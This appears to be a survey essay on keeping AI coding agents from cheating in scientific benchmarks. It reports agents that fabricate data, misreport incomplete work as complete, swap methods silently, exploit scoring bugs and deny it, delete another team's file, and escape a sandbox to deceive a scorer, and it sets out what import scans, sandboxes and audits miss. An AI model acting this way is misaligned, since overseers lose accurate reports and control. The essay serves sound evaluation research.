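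The ban on hard-coded answers targets outputs that someone prepared in advance for the task. It can't exclude every fixed number from the code, because the weights 1/6 and 1/3 are part of what the model has to know in this test.

*WorldSolver*, the benchmark in which agents write the missing solver for a physics simulation, prohibits hard-coded animations, keyframes, precomputed trajectories and tables of motion made for a particular scene. It also bars existing simulation engines and network access. Agents can still use NumPy, SciPy and Numba, which speeds up Python code. SciPy's solve_ivp is less of a problem here than in the Runge–Kutta test, because it can advance equations in time but doesn't supply the equations for cloth or water, or a way to handle collisions.

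Agents receive a ready-made environment that specifies the shapes, materials, outside forces and cameras. It also gives the name, shape and unit of every output, so agents don't have to guess the format as they did in Ho and Li's unguided runs. They can edit only the solver and have 30 minutes to write it. The 168 tasks come from 61 computer-graphics papers and cover seven areas, including fluids, cloth and rigid bodies. The score averages a vision model's rating of 20 frames from the resulting video and numerical checks of physical rules, such as conservation of mass.

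GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7, while the other five models scored between 17.1 and 29.3. Every model submitted a solver at least 88% of the time, but the share of solvers that ran to the end and produced valid output ranged from 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38% for Kimi K2.7 Code. Only 41% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers and 8% of Kimi's reached 60 points. We can't tell from these scores how much the ban on engines lowered performance, because no group of agents had an engine. The low figures also reflect programming errors and expired time limits, as well as gaps in physics.

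Some physical checks passed when almost nothing moved. In one task, wind should spin a turbine and leave a spiral of smoke behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol's turbine barely moved but got a perfect physics score, because forces and momentum balance easily in a scene that is almost still. Only the visual rating revealed the failure. A wrong method could satisfy these checks, just as it could satisfy the 1% tolerance for Euler's method.

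The same code can be the required result in one test and a fallback in another. In the condition with CP-SAT through Python, Wang and colleagues had to forbid a "pure-Python fallback" because the models otherwise wrapped the call to CP-SAT in code that passed hard instances to a search procedure the models had written. Writing such a procedure was the whole task in the standard-library condition, so allowing it with CP-SAT would have mixed the two conditions and made the comparison meaningless. The prompt therefore told the models to stop with a clear error if CP-SAT was unavailable. Removing fallbacks from the scaffold would not have been enough, because the models had written these fallbacks themselves.

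### All three rules in one evaluation

Alfred and Sundararaghavan ban all three kinds of aid in their test of materials equations. Their agent does not pick an equation from a fixed library of templates, as some systems do. If it fails, it cannot fall back on a template or library function, as other agents do, or on a hard-coded equation. These rules apply to the part of the run that supplies the equation, where the model has to recall it without search tools or documents and turn it into code.

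The agent keeps its tools for the rest of the run. Keeping the tool that selected the right range of data for the Paris law is harder to justify than keeping the least-squares routine, since knowing where a law applies is arguably part of knowing the law.

Banning templates, library calls and hard-coded answers ensures that the equation came from the model, but not that it is right, as the incomplete versions of Kuhn's equation show. Alfred and Sundararaghavan therefore go too far when they write that their strict design ensures that completed tasks reflect "genuine LLM understanding".

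In one variation, Alfred and Sundararaghavan let the agents take Kuhn's equation from a paper. GPT-5's first attempt to read the PDF returned a single character, so it switched to a web version and found the complete equation. GPT-4 treated an error message as valid output and carried on. Access to the paper helped it only in part, and its equation still lacked a term. As with CP-SAT, the benefit depended on how well the model could use what it was given.

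In another variation, Alfred and Sundararaghavan hard-coded Kuhn's equation into the task and asked the models to extend it to molecules under strain, for which the literature has no established equation. This did not break the ban on hard-coded answers, because Kuhn's equation was no longer the result being tested. Both models gave different equations from run to run, and sometimes none. When the molecule is stretched, the energy gap should peak at 25% strain, but in a GPT-5 equation printed in the paper, it peaks at no more than 12.5%. The runs still reported success.

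Every version of the experiment ran without a fallback, so the results can't show how many failures a fallback would have hidden overall. But it would have hidden none for the Hall–Petch relation and the Paris law, because both models supplied the correct equations.

### When the agent writes its own aid

The main objection to these bans is that they could hide real ability by stopping a capable agent from building the aid itself. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) provide the best test of this objection in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six coding agents 80 short programming problems in each of four deliberately odd languages. One, Brainfuck, has eight one-character commands and no variables or named functions. The prompt explained the language and included a few short patterns, such as how to copy a number, so the agents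 didn't have to know it beforehand. The agents could test programs as often as they liked and had three submissions per problem. Solving a problem required one submission to pass all six hidden tests.

The two strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck directly. They wrote a generator, a program in a familiar language whose output is Brainfuck code. On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a generator in Python, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed every test. The generator could give names to memory cells and reuse working pieces, while handwritten Brainfuck requires the author to keep track of every position. Sharma and colleagues then varied the language of the generator, and in a further condition banned generators altogether:

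| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

Part of the drop in the last row may have come from making programs harder to test. To enforce the ban, Sharma and colleagues removed the agents' access to the command line, which the agents normally used to run tests. In a separate experiment, Opus solved more problems when it could run more tests. If the ban also made testing harder, the figures of 27 and 29 understate how well the agents can write Brainfuck by hand.

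Whether the generator is a way around the test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The last row is the relevant one if the claim is that a model can write Brainfuck directly. But banning generators makes little sense if the claim is that it can produce correct Brainfuck programs, because the agents received neither a generator nor a stored solution, and writing a working generator requires understanding how the language behaves. Similarly, a model that forgot the Runge–Kutta weights but wrote a short program to solve the four equations for them would have shown more understanding than one that recited them. A program that tried random weights until the evaluator's checker accepted them would have shown much less. The Brainfuck agents had little opportunity for such guessing, because they had only three submissions per problem and learned only how many hidden tests each one had passed.

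Weaker agents can solve many more problems when given helper code from another agent. Sharma and colleagues collected general-purpose code for building generators, mostly from Opus's runs, and gave it to weaker agents. The code contained no solutions to the test problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, the same as Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Written advice describing the same strategy had almost no effect, with Sonnet staying at 12 and GPT-5.4 mini reaching 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 problems even with the code, up from 4, so using it still takes some skill.

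Opus wrote most of this helper code, so in its runs that code is evidence of ability. In Sonnet's runs the same code is a library, and a no-fallback test of whether a model can work out how to program in Brainfuck would have to bar it. The rule therefore has to depend on who writes the code and when, not only on what the code does. For example, every agent could start in an empty folder and be allowed to use any program it writes there during the test.

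Even then, Opus's 64 solved problems are not 64 independent demonstrations that it can program in Brainfuck. The agents worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept their files, so they could reuse a helper from an early problem in many later ones. An evaluator who wants independent results would have to empty the folder after each problem, which would make the agent rebuild its tools every time.

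## How evaluators catch shortcuts the agent writes itself

An agent that can write code can also write its own fallback, as the models in the constraint-solver experiment did openly. Other fallbacks are harder to spot, such as a simplified surrogate that solves an easier problem than the one in the task, a lookup table of answers the agent has stored, or invented data in a file that looks like a simulation's output.

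### Invented data and missing components

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) describes how agents come to invent data. In each of its 30 physics tasks, the agent receives a published paper and must write the paper's algorithms from scratch and reproduce its numbers. Experts had already reproduced every paper. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but 21% for the accuracy of its data, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

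In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into an error or a calculation that wouldn't converge, and then filled the output files using shortcuts such as a simplified formula or hard-coded values. One task called for the density-matrix renormalisation group, which finds the lowest-energy state of a chain of interacting quantum particles by building up the chain and then sweeping along it repeatedly to refine the state. The agent's program had code for both stages, but the sweeps only repeated the build-up, and the figures came from exponential decay formulas with hard-coded constants. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. Qiu and colleagues don't count how often agents in PRBench invented data.

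There are counts for machine learning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 runs in which an agent tried to reproduce published experiments from 12 areas of the field. They put the rate of robust execution at 93%, but only 13 runs (43%) passed every check. The other 17 had one or more of these faults:

| Fault | Runs, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed to be complete | 16 |
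| Changed the experimental set-up without reporting it | 6 |
| Replaced the core method | 5 |
| Ran at too small a scale to test the paper's claim | 4 |
| Reported correct values under non-standard names | 2 |

Of the shortcuts agents write themselves, replacing a method is the closest to a fallback. One experiment combined a search component, which finds relevant passages, with a generator, which writes an answer from them. The generator wouldn't compile, so the agent replaced it with an exact-text lookup. The scores still came out as expected, although the agent had trained nothing.

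All but one of the 17 faulty runs stopped early, so at least four of the five replacements happened in runs that also stopped early. That fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that agents cut corners when they run short of memory or time. The 13 clean runs are weak evidence of what the model knows, because in one step of the workflow the agent finds and copies existing code from official sources.

### What each check would stop

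Evaluators have several checks against such shortcuts. Here they are in rough order of strength, applied to the test of whether a model can write the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method:

| Check | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | Shortcuts by an agent that obeys them | Shortcuts by an agent that doesn't |
| Scan for barred imports and calls | An ordinary import of solve_ivp | A disguised import, or Euler's method in the agent's own code |
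| Sandbox without SciPy or a network | Any use of solve_ivp | Euler's method in the agent's own code |
| Review of the command history | Opening a file that contains the expected answers | Answers the agent remembers |
| Hidden and varied inputs | A table of answers to the example equations | Euler's method with 10,000 tiny steps, which is off by only 0.005% for y′ = y at t = 1 |
| Semantic audit | Euler's method under the name "Runge–Kutta" | Code that the auditor misunderstands |

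The step-halving check would also detect Euler's method, but many scientific methods can't be identified by such a simple test. The checks test different things, so a stronger one doesn't replace all the weaker ones.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

PRBench's instructions explicitly banned hard-coded outputs, but agents produced them anyway. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to agents gradually drifting from their original instructions over a long run of writing and debugging. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores, yet disavowed such strategies when asked about them. This suggests that the models knew the behavior was unwanted. Repeating the rules during the run might counter drift, but it is unlikely to help with an agent that knowingly breaks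 them.

More detailed instructions may not help much either. Yu and colleagues compared their auditing system with several others, including Claude Code, and gave them all equivalent descriptions of the required data, settings and constraints. Claude Code still often skipped parts of a neural network or lowered the image resolution to get a program to finish.

Evaluators can't rely on asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated. According to the security news site CyberScoop, UK AISI found in July 2026 that models failed to acknowledge when they were cheating. When a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rule was wrong. More capable models were no more likely to cheat than others, and the researchers suspected the cause was how developers train the models.

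Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The first, second, fifth and seventh rates below are from the tracker's front page, and the others are from Faisal's article.

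| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These scenarios involve ordinary tasks, not tests of scientific knowledge. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a model would fake a simulation, but they suggest that instructions alone are much less reliable with some models than with others.

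Cheating also matters more on harder tests. Solving another 4% of the tasks through undetected cheating hardly changes the score of a model that honestly solves 80%, but it doubles the score of one that honestly solves 4%.

### Scanning the code and closing the sandbox

A scan searches the submitted program for barred packages and function calls. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it finds only what its author listed and may miss a package loaded without an ordinary import line. It can also raise false alarms. In the Runge–Kutta test, a scan for any mention of SciPy would reject a program that used the package only to look up a physical constant.

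Zhang and Chen (2026), in *ORBIT-Q*, show that a scan can miss shortcuts even when nobody disguises them. Their benchmark has 12 research-level tasks in quantum computing, such as finding the lowest energy of a quantum system using an adjustable circuit. The agent must carry out the quantum part of each task in a particular software framework and may not write its own simulator, which reverses the usual rule of a no-fallback test.

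ORBIT-Q's automatic scan checks that the program imports the required framework, imports no rival framework and doesn't interfere with the tests. But a program can still pass if it imports the framework, uses it only to look up the matrix that defines each quantum operation, and does the rest of the simulation in its own NumPy code.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent works. If it doesn't contain SciPy, the code can't call SciPy, however it is written. The restrictions have to cover the agent as well as its finished program, as the example of *The Little Scientist* showed.

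PRBench ran its agents in a sandbox and gave them only the task and the paper, with no access to the reference results. This didn't stop the agents from fabricating data, because they could do that without outside material.

A sandbox can encourage shortcuts. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the agent couldn't download the pretrained weights of PEGASUS, a text-summarising model, so it trained the model from scratch. This invalidated the comparison with the published results. An evaluator who cuts off the network should therefore supply every file the task legitimately needs, or the agent will face the same problem in every run.

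Sandboxes aren't always secure either. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Reading the command history

The command history shows what the agent did to reach its answer. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to enforce a strict from-scratch rule in a benchmark of 200 software tasks. The tasks aren't scientific. In each one, the agent receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not inspect, and it has to write a program that behaves the same way.

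An agent could avoid the work by finding the original source code online or by reverse-engineering the supplied copy. The prompt forbids both. After the run, an automated judge searches the command history for violations, such as copying a code repository, installing packages from a public registry or running a disassembler. A single violation gives the run a score of zero, however good the submitted program is.

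The severe penalty makes false alarms more harmful. If the judge treated every installation from a registry as a breach, an agent that installed a harmless package for formatting dates would also get zero. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the permitted packages in advance or by having a person review each flagged installation before it counts as a violation.

One of the programs Chen and colleagues use, gomplate, fills in text templates and has public source code, which a model may have read in training. The judge can't detect this kind of contamination, because remembering a function leaves no trace in the command history. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their enforcement makes observing the program the agent's only source of information beyond the documentation.

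### Hidden and varied inputs

Hidden tests catch lookup tables because an agent can't store answers to questions it hasn't seen. They also reveal missing parts of a program. In one attempt at gomplate, an agent running GPT-5.5 read the full list of the program's function groups near the start but left out six of them, which caused 126 hidden tests to fail.

Hidden tests only compare outputs, so a program that forwarded each input to the supplied copy of gomplate would pass them all. Chen and colleagues therefore ban such wrappers separately.

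Testing several different quantities makes a surrogate easier to catch. One PRBench task required a model of the atomic nucleus in which every proton and neutron moves in a field that depends on all the others, so the program has to recalculate the field until it is consistent with the particles' motion. The agent solved a simpler problem with a fixed field. It got the total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei reasonably right, so it might have passed a test of those quantities alone. The energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, far outside the tolerance of 0.5 million, because they depend heavily on the part the agent left out.

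Evaluators can also vary the inputs. PRBench gives the agent the full text of the paper, which may contain some of the numbers the agent is supposed to reproduce. If evaluators changed a temperature or a particle number from the published value, copying those numbers would give the wrong answer, though an expert would have to calculate a new reference result.

### Mathematical checks on the answer

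An evaluator can test a simulation's calculation even without a reference result. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) automates this with three agents. One turns a request into a precise specification, a second writes and runs the solver, and a third, the judge, checks the work of the other two. Before the run, the judge checks whether the problem has a single stable solution, whether the numerical method converges to it, and whether the error can be bounded. After the run, it checks that the result obeys physical rules.

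In a simulation of burning methane, for example, the judge rejected the explicit fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. Some reactions are about ten billion times faster than others, so the method would need impractically small steps to remain stable. In a test with computed tomography, which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken at many angles, the pipeline without the judge assumed the angles covered 360° instead of 180°. The resulting image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values where none should be negative.

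Across 134 test cases, the judge reduced silent failures (wrong answers that give no sign of being wrong) from 42% to 1.5%. But Yang used 12 of these cases to design the judge's checks, so success on those was to be expected. The paper also gives 42% as the failure rate without the judge on those 12 alone, so it is unclear how Yang got the figure for all 134.

A second experiment is more convincing. Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved in their own research, and an independent coordinator collected all 72 before the pipeline ran on any of them. The pipeline solved 53% without the judge and 89% with it. On the 24 hardest problems, the rate rose from 29% to 79%. With the judge, eight of the 72 problems remained unsolved, but only two of the 134 (1.5%) were silent failures, so most of the eight presumably came with a warning.

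Yang's silent failures are mistakes, not deliberate shortcuts, but the same mathematical checks would expose many surrogates and much invented data. They would not expose an accurate fallback, such as a library routine or a stored exact solution, because they test whether the answer is accurate, not whether the model supplied the method.

### Semantic audits

A semantic audit examines the method directly. In ORBIT-Q, it comes after the functional tests and the import scan. GPT-5.5 reads the submitted source code and records on a form, among other things, whether the required framework does the central calculation, whether the program contains a hard-coded answer or exploits a weakness in the tests, and whether it follows the physical procedure in the task. The model has to give reasons and state its confidence. Human experts then decide ambiguous cases.

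Zhang and Chen break down 60 runs in one framework, TensorCircuit-NG. Four models attempted the 12 tasks, and GPT-5.5 attempted them again with a checklist of performance tips.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Valid | 42 |
| No program submitted | 6 |
| Ran out of time or memory | 3 |
| Crashed | 1 |
| Refused on safety grounds | 2 |
| Bypassed the required framework | 3 |
| Departed from the stated problem | 3 |

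Output tests can miss the kinds of failure in the last two rows. Zhang and Chen confirm that some programs passed the numerical test while doing the quantum calculation entirely in their own array code. If all six programs in those rows passed that test, the success rate with numerical tests alone would have been 80% instead of 70%.

GPT-5.5 judged programs that it had written itself, so it may have favoured them. Three of the six breaches were in its own programs, so there is no clear sign of favouritism, but six cases are too few to rule it out. The breakdown contains only final verdicts, so it doesn't show how often the human experts overruled the model.

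Yu and colleagues' audit has three parts. A numerical check compares the results with the published ones. A structural check compares the network of function calls in the agent's code with that of the original method to find components that are missing or replaced with empty placeholders. A semantic check compares the code's logic and the run's logs with the paper's claims and procedure.

The researchers switched off the three checks one at a time to see what each contributed. With all three on, the reproductions had an average quality score of 44.2 out of 100. The average fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check, and 5.5 without the semantic check. Removing the semantic check also made the results much more erratic.

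This is only indirect support for the view that a semantic check matters most, because the score measures the overall quality of the work, not the number of shortcuts each check caught. Yu and colleagues also call a run clean if it passes their three checks, so a run with a shortcut that all three miss counts as clean. A better test would plant known shortcuts in some programs, mix these with programs that have none, and count both the shortcuts the auditor misses and the shortcut-free programs it wrongly flags.

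### When a legitimate method looks like a breach

Stricter audits also create more false alarms. Many ORBIT-Q tasks require a variational method, which adjusts a circuit step by step to lower the energy of a quantum system. For a small system, a program can instead calculate the lowest energy exactly with standard matrix algebra. This is legitimate physics and gives a better answer, but ORBIT-Q forbids it unless the task allows it, because an agent could use the exact value to fake the variational results.

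That rule is sensible in a test of variational methods, but read literally, it also forbids an agent from checking its work against the exact value, which a careful physicist would do. The auditor should trace whether the exact value affects the submitted output. If the task were just to find the lowest energy, the exact method should pass.

ORBIT-Q bans self-written simulators, so it fails a program that correctly simulates a quantum circuit in plain NumPy. But that program may be better evidence that the model understands quantum mechanics than one that calls a framework. A no-fallback test of that knowledge should count it as a success.

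Some breaches are due as much to the framework as to the agent. Codex with GPT-5.5 produced 10 valid solutions out of 12 in TensorCircuit-NG, 8 in PennyLane, and 4 each in TorchQuantum and MindQuantum. Zhang and Chen found that agents sometimes tried the required framework first and wrote their own code only after discovering that a feature was missing or too slow. Zhang and Chen also wrote TensorCircuit-NG and had working reference solutions in it for every task, so an agent using it never faced an impossible requirement.

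Other false alarms are clerical. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the agent calculated the right scores for a document-search system but saved them under names that the checker didn't recognise. The checker reported an error, and the audit listed the run as faulty. This happened in two of the 30 runs. At least one had also stopped early, so correcting the names would have added at most one clean run.

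Evaluators can store the test result separately from the audit verdict and keep the lines of code that led to the verdict. Readers who consider an exact solution or a self-written simulator legitimate can then recalculate the score under their own rule.

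## What a pass or a failure shows about knowledge

Suppose a model passes the Runge–Kutta test with every fallback barred, and a semantic audit confirms that its code computes the four slopes and weights them correctly. The method came from the model, but the finished code would look the same whether the model recited a routine found in many textbooks, remembered the slopes and solved for the weights, or derived the whole method from a Taylor series.

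A model can pass a recall test by reciting the result, but that isn't evidence that it could work out a result that isn't in any textbook.

### Looking for traces of copying

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) searched what agents wrote for recitation. The researchers, from UK AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asked four models to build and train biological AI tools from either a paper's abstract or its full text. Each attempt had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. One of the tools was ProteinMPNN, which proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. Its paper dates from 2022 and its code is public, so the models may have read both in training.

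Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the transcripts of all 72 attempts for implementation details the agent hadn't received. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 attempts, all on ProteinMPNN, and suggestive evidence in another 17. The researchers also measured how much of each agent's code matched the original program in stretches of at least 25 tokens (the names and symbols that make up code). The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 working from ProteinMPNN's abstract.

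Both checks make mistakes. The transcript judge flagged 14 of the 36 attempts with the full paper and 10 of the 36 without it, so it may have mistaken some details from the paper for memories. The code comparison misses anything the model remembers but writes differently. For example, when Kimi K3 worked from ProteinMPNN's abstract, it showed clear signs of recall in one attempt and suggestive signs in another, but its average overlap was 0.1%.

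The performance of the finished tools is more informative. When the researchers ran ProteinMPNN's own training code under the same 12-hour limit, the resulting tool reached 89% of the released tool's score. A model that only recited that code should have produced a tool with a similar score. Opus averaged 101% working from the abstract and 110% working from the paper, so it probably did more than recite, perhaps by tuning its program to the time limit and the metric. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% working from the abstract, and neither check found any sign of recall. This is good evidence that it rebuilt the method, although the abstract names the type of neural network to use.

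The same model also shows that an agent can pass a memorisation check without doing the task. For a second tool, RFdiffusion3, the agents had to train a program that generates protein shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on average, again with no sign of recall, but it had submitted a lookup table of known structures instead of training a program. The memorisation checks found nothing because the agent had 51,000 known structures in the training data it was given and didn't need to remember any. Comparing its outputs with the public protein database exposed the shortcut, since 86–98% of the shapes in each attempt were nearly identical to entries there.

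### Problems newer than the model

A model can't recite a result that appeared after its training data ends. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) used this to test for contamination. Its agents received a research question from a published machine-learning study, designed and ran their own experiments, and wrote a conclusion. The F1 score combines the share of an agent's claims that match the published findings with the share of those findings that the agent recovered.

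Older papers could get higher scores because the model remembers them or because they pose easier questions. Wang and colleagues therefore compared papers of similar difficulty. These are the results for an agent running GPT-5:

| Difficulty | Published before the training cutoff | Published after it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
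| Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

With all difficulty levels combined, GPT-5 averages about 44 on the older papers and 30 on the newer ones. Part of this gap, which looks like contamination, arises because a third of the older tasks were easy, compared with one in twelve of the newer ones. Weighting each level by its share of all 30 tasks reduces the gap from about 15 points to 7, and almost all of the remaining gap comes from the medium tasks. A second model, o4-mini, did slightly better on newer papers than on older ones at the medium level and clearly better at the hard level.

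Wang and colleagues report no strong sign of contamination but say this doesn't rule it out. With one to eight tasks in each group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. They also argue that an agent that remembers a paper still has to write code, run it and interpret the output. These steps offer less protection against contamination than they seem to, because the score depends only on the final conclusion. An agent could run a poor experiment and report the finding it remembers.

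### Solving a problem without matching the published answer

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested recall by measuring how often a model's solution to a research problem matched the published one. A language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, into problem statements that left out the solutions. A second model proposed a method from each statement alone, with no search tools, and revised it after criticism from itself and another model. A judge model scored whether the proposal would solve the problem and, separately, whether it matched the paper's method.

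Over 70% of the proposals from the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, counted as solutions, but at most 19% matched the published method. Mishra and colleagues take the gap as evidence of "genuine problem-solving" rather than recall. The gap makes it unlikely that the model was reciting these particular papers, but it doesn't rule out reciting others. On one problem, about calibrating the confidence of a neural network, the published method borrowed an idea from neuroscience, while the models proposed established probabilistic methods. Those proposals counted as different from the published method, but the models could have learned them from earlier publications.

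A match with the paper is also ambiguous. Two models independently arrived at the published solution to a problem about storing hierarchical data, which was to move a known type of memory network into curved space. They could have remembered the paper, or the idea may be a natural next step for anyone who knows about both that type of network and curved space.

The standard behind the 70% was also lenient, since nobody implemented the proposals. In a smaller study with problems from ICLR 2026, 20 researchers compared models' solutions with the published ones without knowing which was which. When judging which solved the problem better, they preferred the model's solution in 73.5% of the comparisons where they chose a winner. But they agreed with each other only slightly on that question (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

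### Worlds with altered laws

An evaluator can change the science so that reciting known results fails. For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance, or a force reverses direction over time. Others contain invisible particles. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the agent places test particles and receives noisy measurements of their paths. It then submits a written explanation and a Python function that predicts motion. The researchers keep 11 worlds private so that their laws don't end up in training data.

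A pass requires both a prediction error below 10% and an explanation that a judge model rates at 0.9 or more out of 1. More accurate predictions do not always come with better explanations. GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus had a slightly higher average explanation score (0.61 against 0.59) and passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and adjust its parameters instead of reconsidering the law.

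Opus passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% when a pass on any of five attempts counted. It also did better when it chose its own experiments than when the researchers placed the particles at random, which is hard to explain by recitation alone.

Altering the laws prevents a model from reciting the standard answer, but it may still pick from other answers it knows. For example, physicists have long studied forces that fade quickly with distance, so a model that recognises the pattern can write down the textbook formula. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are unusual rather than truly novel. Even the best models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as extra dimensions, where no familiar formula fits what the agent can see.

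### Removing the result from the model

The methods so far vary the problem and leave the model unchanged. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) instead proposes a six-step method that makes the model forget a known result and then tests whether it can find the result again.

1. Choose a result that a computer can check. Yang suggests a theorem of moderate difficulty, or the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a text.
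2. List everything that would give the result away, which Yang calls its "forget-closure". This includes statements of the result, proofs, code, paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and longer chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct it.
3. Adjust the model's weights to remove all of this, for example by training the model to do badly on the relevant texts.
4. Check the removal. Ask for the result in other words, look for traces of it in the model's internal activations, and see whether a hint or a little retraining brings it back.
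5. Test the model on unrelated subjects to see whether the removal damaged its general abilities.
6. Give the model the permitted axioms and tools and ask for the result. A proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof, or a hidden set of tests decides whether it has succeeded.

Three known weaknesses of unlearning could make recall look like derivation. Because knowledge is entangled, a model can often reconstruct a deleted fact from others that remain. Some methods only suppress a fact, which stays in the weights and can be recovered with the right prompt. A small amount of retraining can also restore a fact that seemed to be gone. The checks in step 4 are meant to detect these problems, but they can only detect traces that the testers think to look for.

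Step 2 is also difficult to apply literally, because the axioms entail the theorem and removing them would leave nothing to derive it from. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to keep. To remove the Runge–Kutta method, an evaluator would delete the formula and its code but keep the Taylor series. Simpson's rule, a standard formula for the area under a curve, is a harder case. It has the same weights as Runge–Kutta once the two middle slopes are combined, so keeping it gives the model a strong hint, but deleting it removes ordinary mathematics that the model may need.

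For the same reason, Yang's claim that a failure would reveal a limit of current models is too strong. The removal may have destroyed something the derivation needs, and a test on unrelated subjects wouldn't show that. Putting the deleted intermediate results back in the prompt would be a better control. If the model still can't finish the derivation, it has probably lost more than the target.

Yang's paper describes the method but reports no experiment. Running one requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models unless their developers take part.

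### Failures with the knowledge intact

A failure is evidence of ignorance only if the model would have passed had it known the result. Often it wouldn't have. In a side experiment, Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on ProteinMPNN in two scaffolds, with the full paper both times. In a simple loop its tool reached 71.9% of the released tool's score, and in Claude Code it reached 0%, probably because the model had trouble with the tool calls. Its knowledge of protein design was the same in both. (This was a single attempt in each scaffold. The scores of the two other models hardly changed.)

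*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, such as calculating how a plate bends or a metal bar hardens. The instructions describe the physics and the numerical method in detail, so the tasks test whether a model can build a working program more than whether it remembers a formula. Fifteen models first wrote each program in one pass, without running it. Six of them then repeated the tasks in two agent loops. Models had five attempts at each task, both in one pass and in the agent loops.

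One agent loop, SimpleAgent, lets the model run Python and read the output, but gives it no internet access or reference results. The other, OpenHands, has more tools and internet access. Some OpenHands agents downloaded files from the benchmark's public repository, which contained tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, so SimpleAgent gives better evidence of what the model itself supplied.

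DeepSeek V4 Flash failed all five one-pass attempts at simulating a vibrating elastic bar, then solved the task in all five attempts in the SimpleAgent loop. The only information the loop added was the results of running the model's own code. The one-pass failures were therefore false negatives, because the model already had the necessary knowledge.

Agent loops can also create false negatives. Kimi K3 solved one version of a task about surfaces pulling apart in all five one-pass attempts. In OpenHands it scored zero, because it used up the two-million-token budget in every run before submitting anything. Across all six models, 83 of 510 OpenHands runs hit a token or time limit, compared with 9 of 510 in SimpleAgent.

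### What repeated attempts can separate

Repeating a test helps to distinguish a slip from ignorance, because slips vary from one attempt to the next. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts, Hamdi and colleagues estimate two probabilities for a fresh set of three:

- at least one success: 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)
- three successes: C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in five attempts, the first estimate is 100% and the second is 10%. Averaged over the 17 tasks, the results were:

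| Model | One pass: at least 1 of 3 | One pass: all 3 | SimpleAgent: at least 1 of 3 | SimpleAgent: all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 65.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 52.4% | 85.3% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% | 42.9% | 85.3% | 57.1% |
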